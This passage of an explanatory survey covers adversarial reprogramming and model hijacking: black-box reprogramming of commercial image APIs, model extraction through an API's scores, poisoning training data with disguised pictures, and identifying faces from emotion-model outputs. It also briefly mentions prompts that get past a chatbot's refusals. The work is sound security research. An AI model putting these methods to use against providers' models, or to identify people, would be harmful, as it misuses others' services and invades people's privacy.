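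This may be what happened with the Chinese-digit networks. Before training, they put almost all MNIST digits into one or a few classes, so most pictures would have needed a similar correction. That would produce high alignment even if the networks could not tell the digits apart.

The approximation is also reliable only for small changes or nearly linear models, whereas an adversarial program can use the full range of pixel values. In practice the attacker recalculates the gradient at every step, so the formula describes one training step better than it describes the finished program.

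Alignment is of limited use for predicting failure because the useful measurement comes only after the attacker has trained the program. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) makes this criticism and adds that the correlation after training is unsurprising. The correlation also has exceptions. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the program, AlexNet trained on ImageNet still classified 76.5% of MNIST digits correctly with a final alignment of 7.2%, while CWNet classified only 45.3% of Chinese digits correctly with 13.6%. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues still listed the lack of a measure that predicts how well a model can be reprogrammed among the field's open problems.

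### Untrained networks

If reprogramming exploits what a network has learned, it should fail on a network with random weights. It mostly did in 2018, when Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram untrained versions of their six networks to classify MNIST digits. Five reached between 10% and 45% accuracy, but the sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93%, almost as high as its trained version. They suspected that the others failed for a mundane reason, such as badly scaled weights, but could not tell whether good programs did not exist or were just hard to find.

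Englert and Lazić followed up on the scaling explanation. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers have no effect. They passed 50 images of random noise through each network to give the layers sensible averages, then froze the network and trained a program. The table compares the resulting MNIST accuracy, in percent, with the 2018 results for the four designs that appear in both studies.

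| Network | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

For the 2022 figures, the researchers enlarged each digit to fill the image and blended it with the program, giving the digit a weight of less than 5%. They changed both the normalisation and the way of combining the images, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that random weights are a much smaller obstacle than the 2018 results suggested, at least for simple digits.

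Englert and Lazić also proved that good programs exist for some random networks. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The network has two layers, with ReLU neurons in the first, and its weights are random: Gaussian in the first layer, and of equal size with random signs in the second.
- The first layer has no more neurons than the input has values (k ≤ d, where k is the width and d the input dimension).
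- There are two classes. One consists of noisy copies of a fixed black-and-white pattern and the other of noisy copies of its negative, with each pixel flipping independently with a probability below one half.
- The input is large, and the brightness and noisiness of the pictures stay within limits that depend on the width. Wider networks tolerate more noise but need fainter pictures.

Under these conditions, the expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network can come as close to 100% as desired. The proof separates the neurons that push the output towards the right answer for the attacker's pattern from those that push it away. The program leaves the helpful neurons alone and gives each unhelpful one a negative bias, which mostly silences it. The attacker has to set k biases using d pixel values, which is why the proof needs the width condition. When k is no larger than d, some choice of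 pixels will almost certainly produce exactly the biases required. The very wide layers in the proof by Williams and colleagues would usually break this condition, so the two results do not combine into a general guarantee.

The theorem has little bearing on deployed models, which have many layers, trained weights and more complicated data. It also shows only that a program exists, and constructing it takes full knowledge of the weights. But it does show that a network doesn't have to learn anything before someone can reprogram it.

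Training can even make reprogramming harder. Englert and Lazić studied two-layer networks trained indefinitely on data whose two classes are very cleanly separated. Every neuron that stays active ends up pointing in one of two directions, one for each class. If the attacker has fixed the label mapping in advance and their pattern lies on the wrong side of those directions, no program does much better than guessing on large inputs. Swapping the two labels would remove this obstacle, and the limit is weak for patterns almost unrelated to the training data. The result fits the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues that simple training data leave a network with little variety to exploit, but Englert and Lazić did not test long training experimentally.

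### Which models are easier to reprogram?

Ideally, the network already separates the inputs that the attacker needs to tell apart. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that an attack can fall short in two ways even with unlimited training examples. The network may give the same label to inputs that need different answers, and then no label mapping can separate them. Or the labels may contain the information, but the attacker's mapping may be too restricted to use it.

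They demonstrated both problems with networks that read upright MNIST digits and returned only the predicted digit. The new task was to tell whether a sideways digit was odd or even. An attacker who could rotate the pictures and freely map the ten labels to odd or even was wrong less than 1% of the time after 50 examples. Without rotations, one of the networks was still wrong 40% of the time after 3,200 examples. With rotations but a mapping that could only divide low digits from high ones, it was wrong 36% of the time. Untrained networks stayed near chance even with rotations and a free mapping. Choosing among four rotations could not make up for the missing training, although Englert and Lazić found that a program with 150,000 adjustable values can do so on easy tasks.

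Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Model Reprogramming Demystified* that better source models are easier to reprogram. Their analysis assumes that the input transformation suits the source model and that networks are extremely wide, which makes them behave like a simpler, well-understood kind of model. In their experiments, deeper VGG and ResNet networks had lower losses on both the original and the new task, as predicted. Plain convolutional networks did not follow this pattern, which Chung and colleagues attribute to a failure of their assumptions. Lower loss did not always mean useful accuracy. When the program was a frame around CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

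That frame was only four pixels wide because the networks accepted images of 32 × 32 pixels. It had 1,344 adjustable values, compared with 264,315 in the 2018 square-counting program. Larger inputs leave room for a larger program, though with diminishing returns. When Zheng and colleagues widened the area containing the digit and program from 64 to 224 pixels for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the program had about fifteen times as many values and MNIST accuracy rose from 76.5% to 90.1%. A larger program may also need more labelled examples. In the 2026 theory, for ReLU networks that return only a label, the number of examples that guarantees a nearly optimal program grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable values.

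A long list of labels helps only if the program can make the network output more than a few of them. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how the number of labels affects the results, and they list this as a limitation.

A model that reacts strongly to small changes in its input should also be easier to reprogram, because the first-order gain is proportional to the size of the gradient g. This matters most when the attacker has to keep the program faint. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the first-order gain is at most ε‖g‖₁, so a small ε allows a large gain only if the model is sensitive. Without such a limit, sensitivity to small changes matters less.

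## Can a model be reprogrammed through an API that shows only its outputs?

A model can be reprogrammed this way, at least for tasks with only a few possible answers, if the API returns scores and the attacker can pay for thousands of queries. White-box training follows the input gradient back through the network, which a customer of a commercial service cannot do. *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) introduced a method that works without this access, black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR), and tested it on two commercially available services. The paper presented BAR as a way to help people with little labelled data, such as medical researchers. Some of its results are weaker than they look. More recent work gets better results from far fewer queries, but it copies what the provider's model has learned and then runs the attacker's task elsewhere.

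### Estimating the gradient from outputs

BAR uses the same kind of adversarial program as the 2018 attack, a border of coloured pixels controlled by a grid of numbers, W. The attacker sends a training picture with the current border and calculates the loss from the scores the API returns. They then change all the numbers in W slightly, at random, and send the picture again. If the loss falls, the change helped, and if it rises, the opposite change would probably have helped. Estimating a gradient from outputs like this is called zeroth-order optimisation.

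Each random change gives one rough estimate of the gradient:

g_j = d × [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)] / β × U_j

Here f(W) is the loss, U_j is a random direction of length 1, β is a small step (0.01 in the experiments) and d is the number of values in W. The difference in loss divided by β is the slope in the direction U_j. Multiplying by U_j turns that slope into a vector, and the factor d compensates for how little of the gradient a single direction usually captures. The attacker averages q of these estimates and moves W a short distance in the opposite direction.

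Suppose there are only two adjustable values and the true gradient, which the attacker cannot see, is (3, −1). In the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the first estimate is 2 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which has the wrong sign for the second value. In the direction (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 3, which gives (4.8, −3.6). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), which matches the true gradient exactly because two directions at right angles span both dimensions.

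A real program has far more dimensions than the attacker can test at each step. In one experiment, a picture 200 pixels wide sat inside an image 299 pixels wide, which left 148,203 adjustable values in the border. Tsai and colleagues used between 1 and 65 random directions per step. Each estimate is therefore mostly noise, and training works only because the noise tends to cancel out over many steps while the useful part adds up.

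Every training picture needs one query with the current border and one with each of the q changed borders. The total number of queries is therefore

iterations × batch size × (q + 1)

An iteration is one update of W, and a batch is the group of pictures used for that update (20 in these experiments). A larger q gives a better estimate but costs more in API fees.

One pass through 930 training pictures with q = 10 takes 930 × 11 = 10,230 queries, the same number that Tsai and colleagues report for one of their runs on Microsoft Custom Vision. At $2 per thousand queries, that run cost $20.46. With batches of 20, one pass updates the border about 47 times. The 2018 square counter needed 100,000 updates with 200 pictures each. Training it through the same endpoint with q = 10 would take 220 million queries and cost $440,000.

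### Several labels for one answer

BAR also changes the label mapping by assigning several of the model's labels to each answer and averaging their scores. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" all stand for autism, the score for autism is the average of their three scores. Tsai and colleagues used five or ten labels per answer for the ImageNet networks they tested, and found that accuracy generally rose with the number of labels.

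They also found a better way to choose the labels than picking them at random. The attacker first sends the training pictures without a trained border and notes which labels the model gives most often for each category. Those labels stand for that category, so the program starts from associations the model already makes. This raised accuracy by roughly three to five percentage points, but it takes extra queries, so the researchers went back to random assignment when they had to pay for queries.

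Before that, they tested BAR on free ImageNet networks, using only the outputs. With ResNet 50, working without gradients lowered accuracy only slightly. BAR scored 70.3% at recognising autism from brain scans, compared with 73.0% for white-box reprogramming, and 81.7% at classifying skin lesions, compared with 82.1%. In an appendix, they also reprogrammed object classifiers to recognise faces. Given a picture of one of 50 people, ResNet 50 reprogrammed with BAR picked the right person 98.3% of the time. That task was easy, though, since the same network trained from scratch reached 95.9%.

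### Tests on commercial services

The first service came from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One of its models sorted pictures into "safe for work" and "not safe for work". Another, for content moderation, had five labels: gore, drugs, explicit nudity, suggestive nudity and safe. The second service, Microsoft Custom Vision, trains a classifier on labelled pictures that a customer uploads. The classifier's original task here was to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign.

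The attacker's tasks were medical. For autism, each input was a grid of correlations between the activity of different brain regions. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, each input was a photograph of a retina, which the model had to grade from 0 (healthy) to 4. The table gives the accuracy in percent and the price of the queries.

| Original task | Attacker's task | q | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
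|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for work or not (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7 | $23.20 |
| Content moderation (Clarifai) | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.1 | $13.52 |
| Content moderation (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3 | $23.04 |
| Content moderation (Clarifai) | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2 | $3.72 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.3 | $11.16 |
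| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

The autism results are better than chance, but modest. Of the 1,034 people in the data, 531 did not have autism, so answering "no autism" every time would be right about 51% of the time. Clarifai's content-moderation model did clearly better, at 67.3%. But the test set had only 104 scans, of which the model got about 70 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 58% and 76%. The apparent gain from raising q from 15 to 25 on this model is only two or three scans. The effect of q is much clearer on Microsoft's service, where using a single random direction per step (q = 1) did no better than guessing.

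The retinopathy result may not be a success. The photographs came from a public data-science competition on Kaggle. *Deep Learning based Early Detection and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) reports that 25,810 of the 35,126 training images (73.5%) are grade 0, or healthy. *A Deep Learning Based Approach for Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy* gives about 73% for the full set of 88,702 images. A program that labeled every eye healthy would therefore score slightly higher than the 72.75% that reprogramming achieved at a cost of $31.68.

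Tsai and colleagues used 5,400 of these images in their main retinopathy experiment and do not give the number in each grade. The grades cannot have been equally common, because an equal split would need 1,080 images of each and the competition's training set has only 708 of the most severe. The score of 72.75% is therefore less impressive than it would be with equally common grades, where guessing would score 20%. The networks they trained from scratch also scored between 67% and 73%, about what one would expect from networks that had learned little beyond the most common answer. Their training method gave extra weight to rare grades, so the program may have learned something that does not show in overall accuracy, but they report no results by grade for Clarifai.

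The Microsoft experiment has a different weakness. Tsai and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model themselves by uploading the pictures to Custom Vision. They could not see inside the model, so the experiment was a fair test of the method, but they did not take over anyone else's model. A customer with labelled brain scans could have uploaded those instead and had the service train an autism classifier directly. The paper also gives two figures for the best result, 67.80% in the table and 69.15% in the text, a difference of one or two scans.

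Clarifai's models are better evidence because the company had built them for its own purposes. But the researchers paid the normal price for every query, so the experiment did not resemble the theft of computing power that Elsayed and colleagues had feared.

### Fewer parameters, but millions of queries

The noise in zeroth-order optimisation increases with the number of adjustable values. *BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a small network to generate a faint pattern for each picture. Most of the network is a freely available image model that stays fixed, so the attacker learns only about 9,000 values, compared with 69,000 for an ordinary learned frame. The pattern covers the whole picture and differs between pictures, so it fits the usual definition of an adversarial program only loosely, although the same network is used for every input.

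BlackVIP also estimates the gradient differently. It shifts all the values by a small random amount, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

[L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / 2c

Here φ is the values being learned, Δ is the random shift and c is its size. Dividing this slope by each entry of Δ gives an estimate for every value at once, so an estimate takes only two queries per picture, however many values there are. The method also carries over some momentum from earlier steps, which smooths out some of the noise.

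A method that makes only two queries per estimate can still make hundreds of millions in total. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, ran BAR and BlackVIP on ten image collections, with CLIP standing in for the commercial service. BAR used 613 million queries and BlackVIP 754 million. Average accuracy was 61.4% for BAR and 62.9% for BlackVIP, compared with 57.2% for CLIP without further training, which matched each picture to the names of the categories.

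The methods did much worse when the service was an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a fixed list of labels. White-box reprogramming of that classifier averaged 56.8% on the ten collections, while BAR averaged 20.4% after 1.7 billion queries. This gap is far larger than the one Tsai and colleagues found between black-box and white-box training. Much of the difference may come from the number of possible answers, which was between two and seven in their medical tasks and is between 10 and 397 in these collections. At the price Clarifai charged Zhang and colleagues in another experiment, about $1.20 per thousand queries, the BAR runs would have cost around $2 million.

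### GPT-4o and the ignored pattern

Zhang and colleagues also tested three newer kinds of model on satellite photographs of ten types of land use. They used 160 labelled photographs for training, 16 of each type, and 8,100 for testing. The models were GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts text and pictures; LLaVA, a free model that also answers questions about pictures; and a Clarifai classifier with a fixed list of labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its costs cover both training and testing.

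| Method | GPT-4o | Cost | Clarifai | Cost | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.4 | $14.60 | – | – | 40.1 |
| BAR | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 | 34.1 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 | 39.4 |
| AReS | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 | 73.1 |

On GPT-4o, BlackVIP gained 0.7 percentage points for an extra $86, and BAR lost a little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o largely ignores the patterns these methods rely on. In an example they publish, GPT-4o correctly described a photograph of a flower with and without a learned pattern, though its written answer mentioned that someone had altered the picture.

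Two other explanations are possible. GPT-4o does not normally return a score for each category, so the researchers asked it to write its confidence in each one, from 0 to 1. If it writes "0.8" for two slightly different pictures, the attacker can't tell which worked better, even if the model's internal calculations differed. The training budget was also small. Judging by the prices, training used about 32,000 queries for BAR and 48,000 for BlackVIP, a tiny fraction of what the same methods used on CLIP.

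The other two columns suggest that a shortage of queries alone doesn't explain the failure. The same budget was enough to reach 68% and 72% accuracy with Clarifai's classifier, where guessing would score around 10%. On LLaVA, both methods did worse than no training at all, even with between one and ten million queries. However, LLaVA also had to give its confidence as text, so coarse scores could still explain both failures.

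The results in the Clarifai column are also stronger evidence than any from 2020 that black-box reprogramming works through a commercial endpoint. The test set is nearly eighty times larger than the autism one, and giving the same answer for every input would score far lower.

### Copying the service instead of reprogramming it

The last row of the table covers AReS, the method Zhang and colleagues propose. The attacker, whom they describe as a customer, sends each training picture to the service once, unaltered, and records the scores. The customer then takes a free image model, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a new final layer to give the same scores as the service. The researchers call this step priming. After priming, the customer trains a visual prompt on the local model with ordinary white-box methods and never contacts the service again.

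For the satellite photographs, that meant 160 queries, which cost about 30 cents on GPT-4o. On Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, queries to CLIP fell from about 10⁸ with BlackVIP to about 10³, and accuracy rose from 70.6% to 86.6%.

Under the 2018 definition, AReS does not reprogram the service. The provider's model does what its owner built it to do, on ordinary pictures, and the new task runs on the customer's own computer. The service passes on knowledge through its scores. Security researchers would class this with model extraction, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish priming from ordinary copying because the local model only has to become easier to reprogram and need not solve the final task, but the difference hardly matters to a provider.

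GPT-4o also contributed less to its 27.8-point gain than it seems. The 59.4% baseline used no labelled examples, while AReS had 160. In a separate test with the same number of examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a visual prompt and a new final layer on the free model alone and reached 80.1%. Priming with GPT-4o's answers therefore added about seven points, and priming with Clarifai's added about three.

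A customer can copy more from a service when its endpoint reveals more. With CLIP as the service, AReS reached 85.7% on the satellite photographs when it received the scores for all ten categories, and 80.1% when it received only the top category and its score. With only the name of the top category, it reached 70.7%, which is lower than the customer could have achieved without the service.

The local model also limits the result. On a collection of food photographs, CLIP scored 85.9% without training, while the primed local model scored 68.8%. On identifying car models, the scores were 65.2% and 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the local model's loss will be close to that of a reprogrammed service, but their proof assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that the two models' outputs stay close after each has been reprogrammed.

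### Models that follow instructions

GPT-4o's 59.4% took no training because the researchers simply described the task to it. Anyone who wants a general-purpose model to do something new can usually ask. In their survey, Ye and colleagues treat such requests as a form of reprogramming, and write every version in the same way:

f′ = O ∘ f ∘ I

The user transforms the input (I), runs the fixed model (f) and translates the output (O), as in the 2018 definition. The versions differ in what the user adds, where it enters the model, and how much translation the output needs.

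| | Model reprogramming | Prompt tuning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user adds | A learned pattern | Learned vectors | Written instructions or worked examples |
| Where it enters | Usually the input | Inside the model | The input |
| How the user reads the answer | Through a label mapping | Directly, or through an added final layer | Directly, or by a simple rule |
| Works through an ordinary API | Yes, with many queries | No | Yes |

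On this view, a few worked examples at the start of a prompt are a program written by hand. Ye and colleagues point out that such programs need no training and that people can read them. Learned patterns usually perform better, but they need labelled data and either gradients or many queries. Larger models can do more with written instructions alone. Neither kind of program can reliably supply a skill that the model never acquired.

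The comparison is useful, but it uses the word "adversarial" loosely. Unlike the owner of an ImageNet classifier, who never meant it to count squares, the owner of a chatbot means it to take on tasks that nobody listed in advance, so a new task is not in itself a misuse. An attacker instead has to get around the provider's restrictions on tasks, which the provider expresses in its terms of service and by training the model to refuse. Carefully worded prompts can sometimes overcome those refusals, and Ye and colleagues call preventing this an unsolved problem. They also ask who is liable when one person uses another's prompt to make a company's model produce something illegal, and find no clear answer in current law or ethics.

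### Who would still use black-box reprogramming?

For most purposes, an attacker would do better with a free model. In 2020, ResNet 50, which anyone can download, already recognised autism more accurately under white-box reprogramming (73.0%) than any of the paid services did under BAR. In the 2026 tests, reaching 80.1% on the satellite photographs required no paid queries, while BlackVIP's 72.1% on Clarifai cost $67.30. An attacker who runs the model locally also avoids the provider's monitoring. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe a detector that analyses the queries from a user's account and eventually bans the account.

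Stealing computing power makes little sense for image classifiers either. The local model in AReS needs 60 milliseconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, about half as long as a query to the service took in the same test. The theft would be worthwhile only if someone else covered the bill, for example through a stolen account, and the attacker had a huge number of pictures to process. Large general-purpose models are more expensive to run, so stealing computing time on them is more worthwhile, but an attacker with access to one would not need a learned pattern.

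Reprogramming a service might be worthwhile if its model had learned something that no free model has learned. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this with a model trained on skin diseases, using a general image model as the local copy. The specialist model scored 62.5% on skin lesions without further training. BlackVIP raised this to 63.2% and AReS to 63.6%. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that specialist knowledge is hard to redirect and hard to copy into a model that lacks the background to represent it.

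Some attackers have to query the provider's model because it is the one they want to learn about. In their training-data tests, Huang and colleagues train the pattern on their own stand-in model, then add it to the record in question and query the provider's model. Training on the stand-in keeps the number of queries low, which they consider essential because heavy querying is expensive and easy to detect.

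An attacker who trains a program through an endpoint may not be able to use it for long. Ye and colleagues note that learned prompts often work only on the model they were trained for, and sometimes only on one version of it. When the provider updates the model, the attacker may have to pay to train the program again.

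## Can a model be put to another use without altering its inputs?

A model can often be put to another use without altering its inputs if the user receives all of its scores and not just its top label. In 2024, researchers used the outputs of emotion-recognition models to work out whose face was in a picture, without changing a pixel. Researchers call this model hijacking, which covers any use of a model for a task its owner did not intend, either by tampering with its training, the earlier method, or by reading more from its outputs than was meant.

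### Hiding a second task in the training data

*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) describes an attacker who can add data to someone else's training set, as can happen in federated learning, where several parties train a model together. The attacker uses the added data to train the model on a second task alongside the one its owner wants.

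Suppose the owner is training a classifier on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits. The attacker pairs each digit with one of the owner's labels, so that "airplane" might stand for 0. Adding plain pictures of zeros with the label "airplane" would work, but anyone who looked through the training data would notice them. The attacker therefore trains a separate network, the Camouflager, to disguise them. It takes a digit x_h and an ordinary photograph x_o and produces a new picture x_c that makes this sum as small as possible:

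‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The first term measures how much the new picture differs from the photograph, pixel by pixel. The second measures how much the new picture's features differ from the digit's, where features are the numbers that an existing image network F computes from each picture. The result looks to a person like the photograph with some odd blemishes, but a neural network can learn to treat it as the digit.

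The hijacked model classified 99% of the test digits correctly. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.2%, only half a percentage point below that of a clean model, so the owner would have little reason for suspicion. But the attack needed a lot of data. The smallest number of disguised pictures Salem and colleagues tried was 10,000, about 17% of the training set.

This attack does alter the inputs. After training, the attacker has to disguise every digit before submitting it, because the model does no better than guessing on undisguised digits. Salem and colleagues wanted this limitation because it makes the second task harder to discover.

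Salem and colleagues name two harms. The first is that the owner could take the blame for an illegal or unethical service, such as one that identifies people in pornographic films. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker uses a free public model instead of paying to run their own. The researchers put the price of hosting a model at between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, so the saving is small and the first harm is more serious.

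In the original design, the hidden task could not have more categories than the owner's task. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this limit by querying the model in two stages, but accuracy on the hidden task fell below 30%. *CAMH* (2024) removed the limit by adding layers that handle the different numbers of categories.

Attackers also need far less data than they did in 2021. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a victim who adapts an existing model using a downloaded distilled dataset, a small set of synthetic pictures that stands in for a much larger collection. With 50 poisoned pictures per category, the resulting models scored over 96% on hidden tasks with ten categories and over 64% on those with 100. Mixing in some real pictures left the hidden task largely intact, but accuracy dropped sharply once these made up more than 70% of the data.

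All of these attacks require access to the training process, which a customer who can only send pictures to a finished face-recognition service does not have.

### Identifying people with an emotion model

In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) proposed an attack that needs no access to training and does not alter the inputs. The attacker has at least one reference picture of each person they want to recognise. They run these pictures through the model and store the outputs, then run a picture of an unknown person through it and find the stored output closest to the new one.

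In this example, an emotion model has three outputs, and an attacker has pictures of two people, Ana and Ben. The numbers are the model's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities.

| Picture | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, reference | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ben, reference | 2.2 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Unknown person | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The model labels all three pictures "happy", so the label alone reveals nothing about identity. The other scores do. The distance between the unknown picture and Ana's is

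√[(1.8 − 2.0)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² + (−0.7 + 1.0)²] ≈ 0.47

The same calculation for Ben gives 2.30, so the attacker concludes that the unknown person is Ana.

The attack can fail when a person's expression changes. If Ana looked surprised in the example, her scores might be −0.5, 0.1 and 2.4. They are at a distance of 4.24 from the scores for her own reference picture and 3.52 from those for Ben's, so the attacker would pick Ben. A good emotion model gives very different scores to different expressions, which makes it harder to use for recognising faces.

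Under the 2018 definition of reprogramming, the input translation h_f leaves the input unchanged here, and only the output translation h_g adapts the model to the new task. The method of Li, Ansari and colleagues, which matches a picture's 1,000 scores to the average scores for each category, works in much the same way when the border is left untrained. The two differ mainly in purpose. The attacker can tell apart more people than the model has labels, as in the experiment that used three scores to sort abstracts into 14 topics.

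Ghorbel and colleagues trained four kinds of network to recognise emotions on CK+, a set of short video clips of people changing from a neutral expression to a strong one. They attacked only their own models, which they hosted on Amazon's SageMaker. They tried the attack first with only the final scores, which a customer might receive, and then with the features inside the network, which normally only someone running the model would see.

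The first test was to identify which of 85 people in the CK+ collection a picture showed. The best networks were right about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Their training data included other pictures of these people. The second test used the Olivetti faces, 400 photographs of 40 people who were not in the training data. A small convolutional network and ResNet-9 were right over 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. MobileNet, a compact design for phones, and a vision transformer did clearly worse in both tests.

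Accuracy reached almost 100% on two small collections, one of nine celebrities and the other of 47 computer-generated people. The celebrity result is weak evidence, because the researchers used an image generator to add emotions to neutral photographs and then matched the edited versions against neutral photographs of the same people. An edited photograph is likely to share its lighting, pose and background with the original.

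The attack was much less successful at inferring ethnicity from models that estimate age or gender. Its accuracy ranged from 27% to 42%, which Ghorbel and colleagues compare with 20% for guessing at random among five groups. But the groups in the UTKFace collection they used are unequal in size, and Song and Shmatikov (2019) report in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that always naming the most common group would be right 42.5% of the time. Unless Ghorbel and colleagues balanced their test pictures, an attacker could have done just as well by always naming that group, without using the model.

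### Is spare capacity the reason?

Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that the models are larger than their tasks require and use the spare capacity to learn things they weren't trained to recognise. An emotion model might learn to recognise glasses, for example. When the query picture showed someone wearing glasses, most of the closest matches did too.

To test this, they made the networks wider and narrower. Wider networks were generally better at identifying people, though the gains were often small. For ResNet-9, the improvement was about 2% on CK+ and 9% on Olivetti.

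Their other experiments fit this explanation badly. They ran the same attack on networks trained to classify photographs of objects and animals, and on an untrained network with random weights. The table shows the percentage of people correctly identified, using results from several parts of the paper. The figures for the emotion models are for the full-size versions in a separate experiment on shrinking the networks, and they are lower than the headline results.

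| Network | Training data | CK+, scores | CK+, features | Olivetti, scores | Olivetti, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Emotions | 30 | 33 | 32 | 56 |
| ResNet-9 | Emotions | 26 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| MobileNet | Emotions | 15 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 63 | 65 | 87 | 91 |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 57 | 68 | 73 | 76 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 49 | 49 | 43 | 49 |
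| Small convolutional | None | 47 | 67 | – | – |

Emotion models were worse at identifying people than networks trained on other things, which suggests that they didn't succeed because they had learned about faces. When the attacker used the small convolutional network's features on CK+, the network was twice as accurate with random weights as after emotion training. Some of the gap between the scores columns comes from the number of outputs, since an ImageNet network returns 1,000 scores and an emotion model only six or seven. But the MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 has just ten outputs, and it identified six times as many Olivetti faces as the emotion version. This result is also evidence against the researchers' view that MobileNet resisted the attack because it is compact. These differences are large enough to be meaningful even if the experiments used different reference pictures.

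Ghorbel and colleagues offer a second explanation for tasks unrelated to the model's training, and it seems to fit the face results better too. A network with random weights computes many random combinations of the pixel values. With enough combinations, similar pictures tend to produce similar outputs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this for linear combinations, and other researchers have shown something comparable for deep random networks. On this account, the network can work without having learned anything about faces, as long as it preserves the similarity already in the pictures. A wider network computes more combinations and should preserve more of that similarity, so the experiment with wider networks supports both explanations.

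Ghorbel and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to compare the pictures directly, without a network. Nearest-neighbour matching does this by picking the most similar reference picture. *Adaptive robust sparse representation for face recognition* (Song, Zhou and Ji, 2026) lists it among the traditional methods that are widely used because they are simple. In *Low-Rank and Eigenface Based Sparse Representation for Face Recognition*, it identified 72.75% of the Olivetti faces, with eight reference pictures per person. The tests differ in their details, but an attacker who had the Olivetti pictures might have done just as well without the emotion model.

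Sometimes the recordings themselves reveal who people are. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (Vimalkanth and Mitra, 2026) tested a model that estimates gaze direction from pictures of an eye. Its three output numbers were enough to identify one of 36 people 72.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. But the true gaze direction identified them 76.4% of the time, so the model had not made them easier to identify. Six numbers describing the position and brightness of the eye picture identified them 95.5% of the time. The researchers trained and tested their attack on different parts of the same recordings, and they warn that the results may not carry over to another session. CK+ also consists of video clips, so some of its pictures may be easy to match for the same reason.

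Song and Shmatikov provide better evidence that training on faces can teach a model about identity. They trained a classifier to tell men from women, then trained a second model to name the person from the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer. The second model was right 33.65% of the time with 500 people, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most common person. They also adapted the gender classifier to recognise people, using a small set of labelled pictures. The adapted model was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same pictures.

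Song and Shmatikov suspect that training on varied faces forces a network to learn general features, which then serve other purposes. In their work, a gender classifier trained on 500 people changed more from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. Emotion training made the networks in Ghorbel and colleagues' experiments worse at identification, but Song and Shmatikov may still be right, because recognising an expression means ignoring many of the differences between people.

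### What a face service can reveal

A service that sells estimates of age or emotion may therefore also reveal who is in the picture, even if its model never learned to recognise people. How much it reveals depends on what the endpoint returns. When Ghorbel and colleagues gave the attacker only the highest few of an ImageNet network's 1,000 scores, accuracy fell, although the top 100 worked nearly as well as all 1,000. When Vimalkanth and Mitra replaced exact gaze direction with one of 128 coarse zones, identification dropped from 72.6% to 38.1%. An emotion service that returns only one of six or seven labels can divide people into at most that many groups per picture.

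Most customers would gain nothing from the attack. They already have the photographs they send to an emotion service, and an ordinary face-recognition model would identify the people in them far more reliably. The leak matters more when someone receives the scores without the pictures. A shop might send footage to an emotion service and pass the scores to an analytics firm, believing them to be anonymous. If the firm could run reference pictures of known people through the same model, it might be able to identify some of the shoppers.

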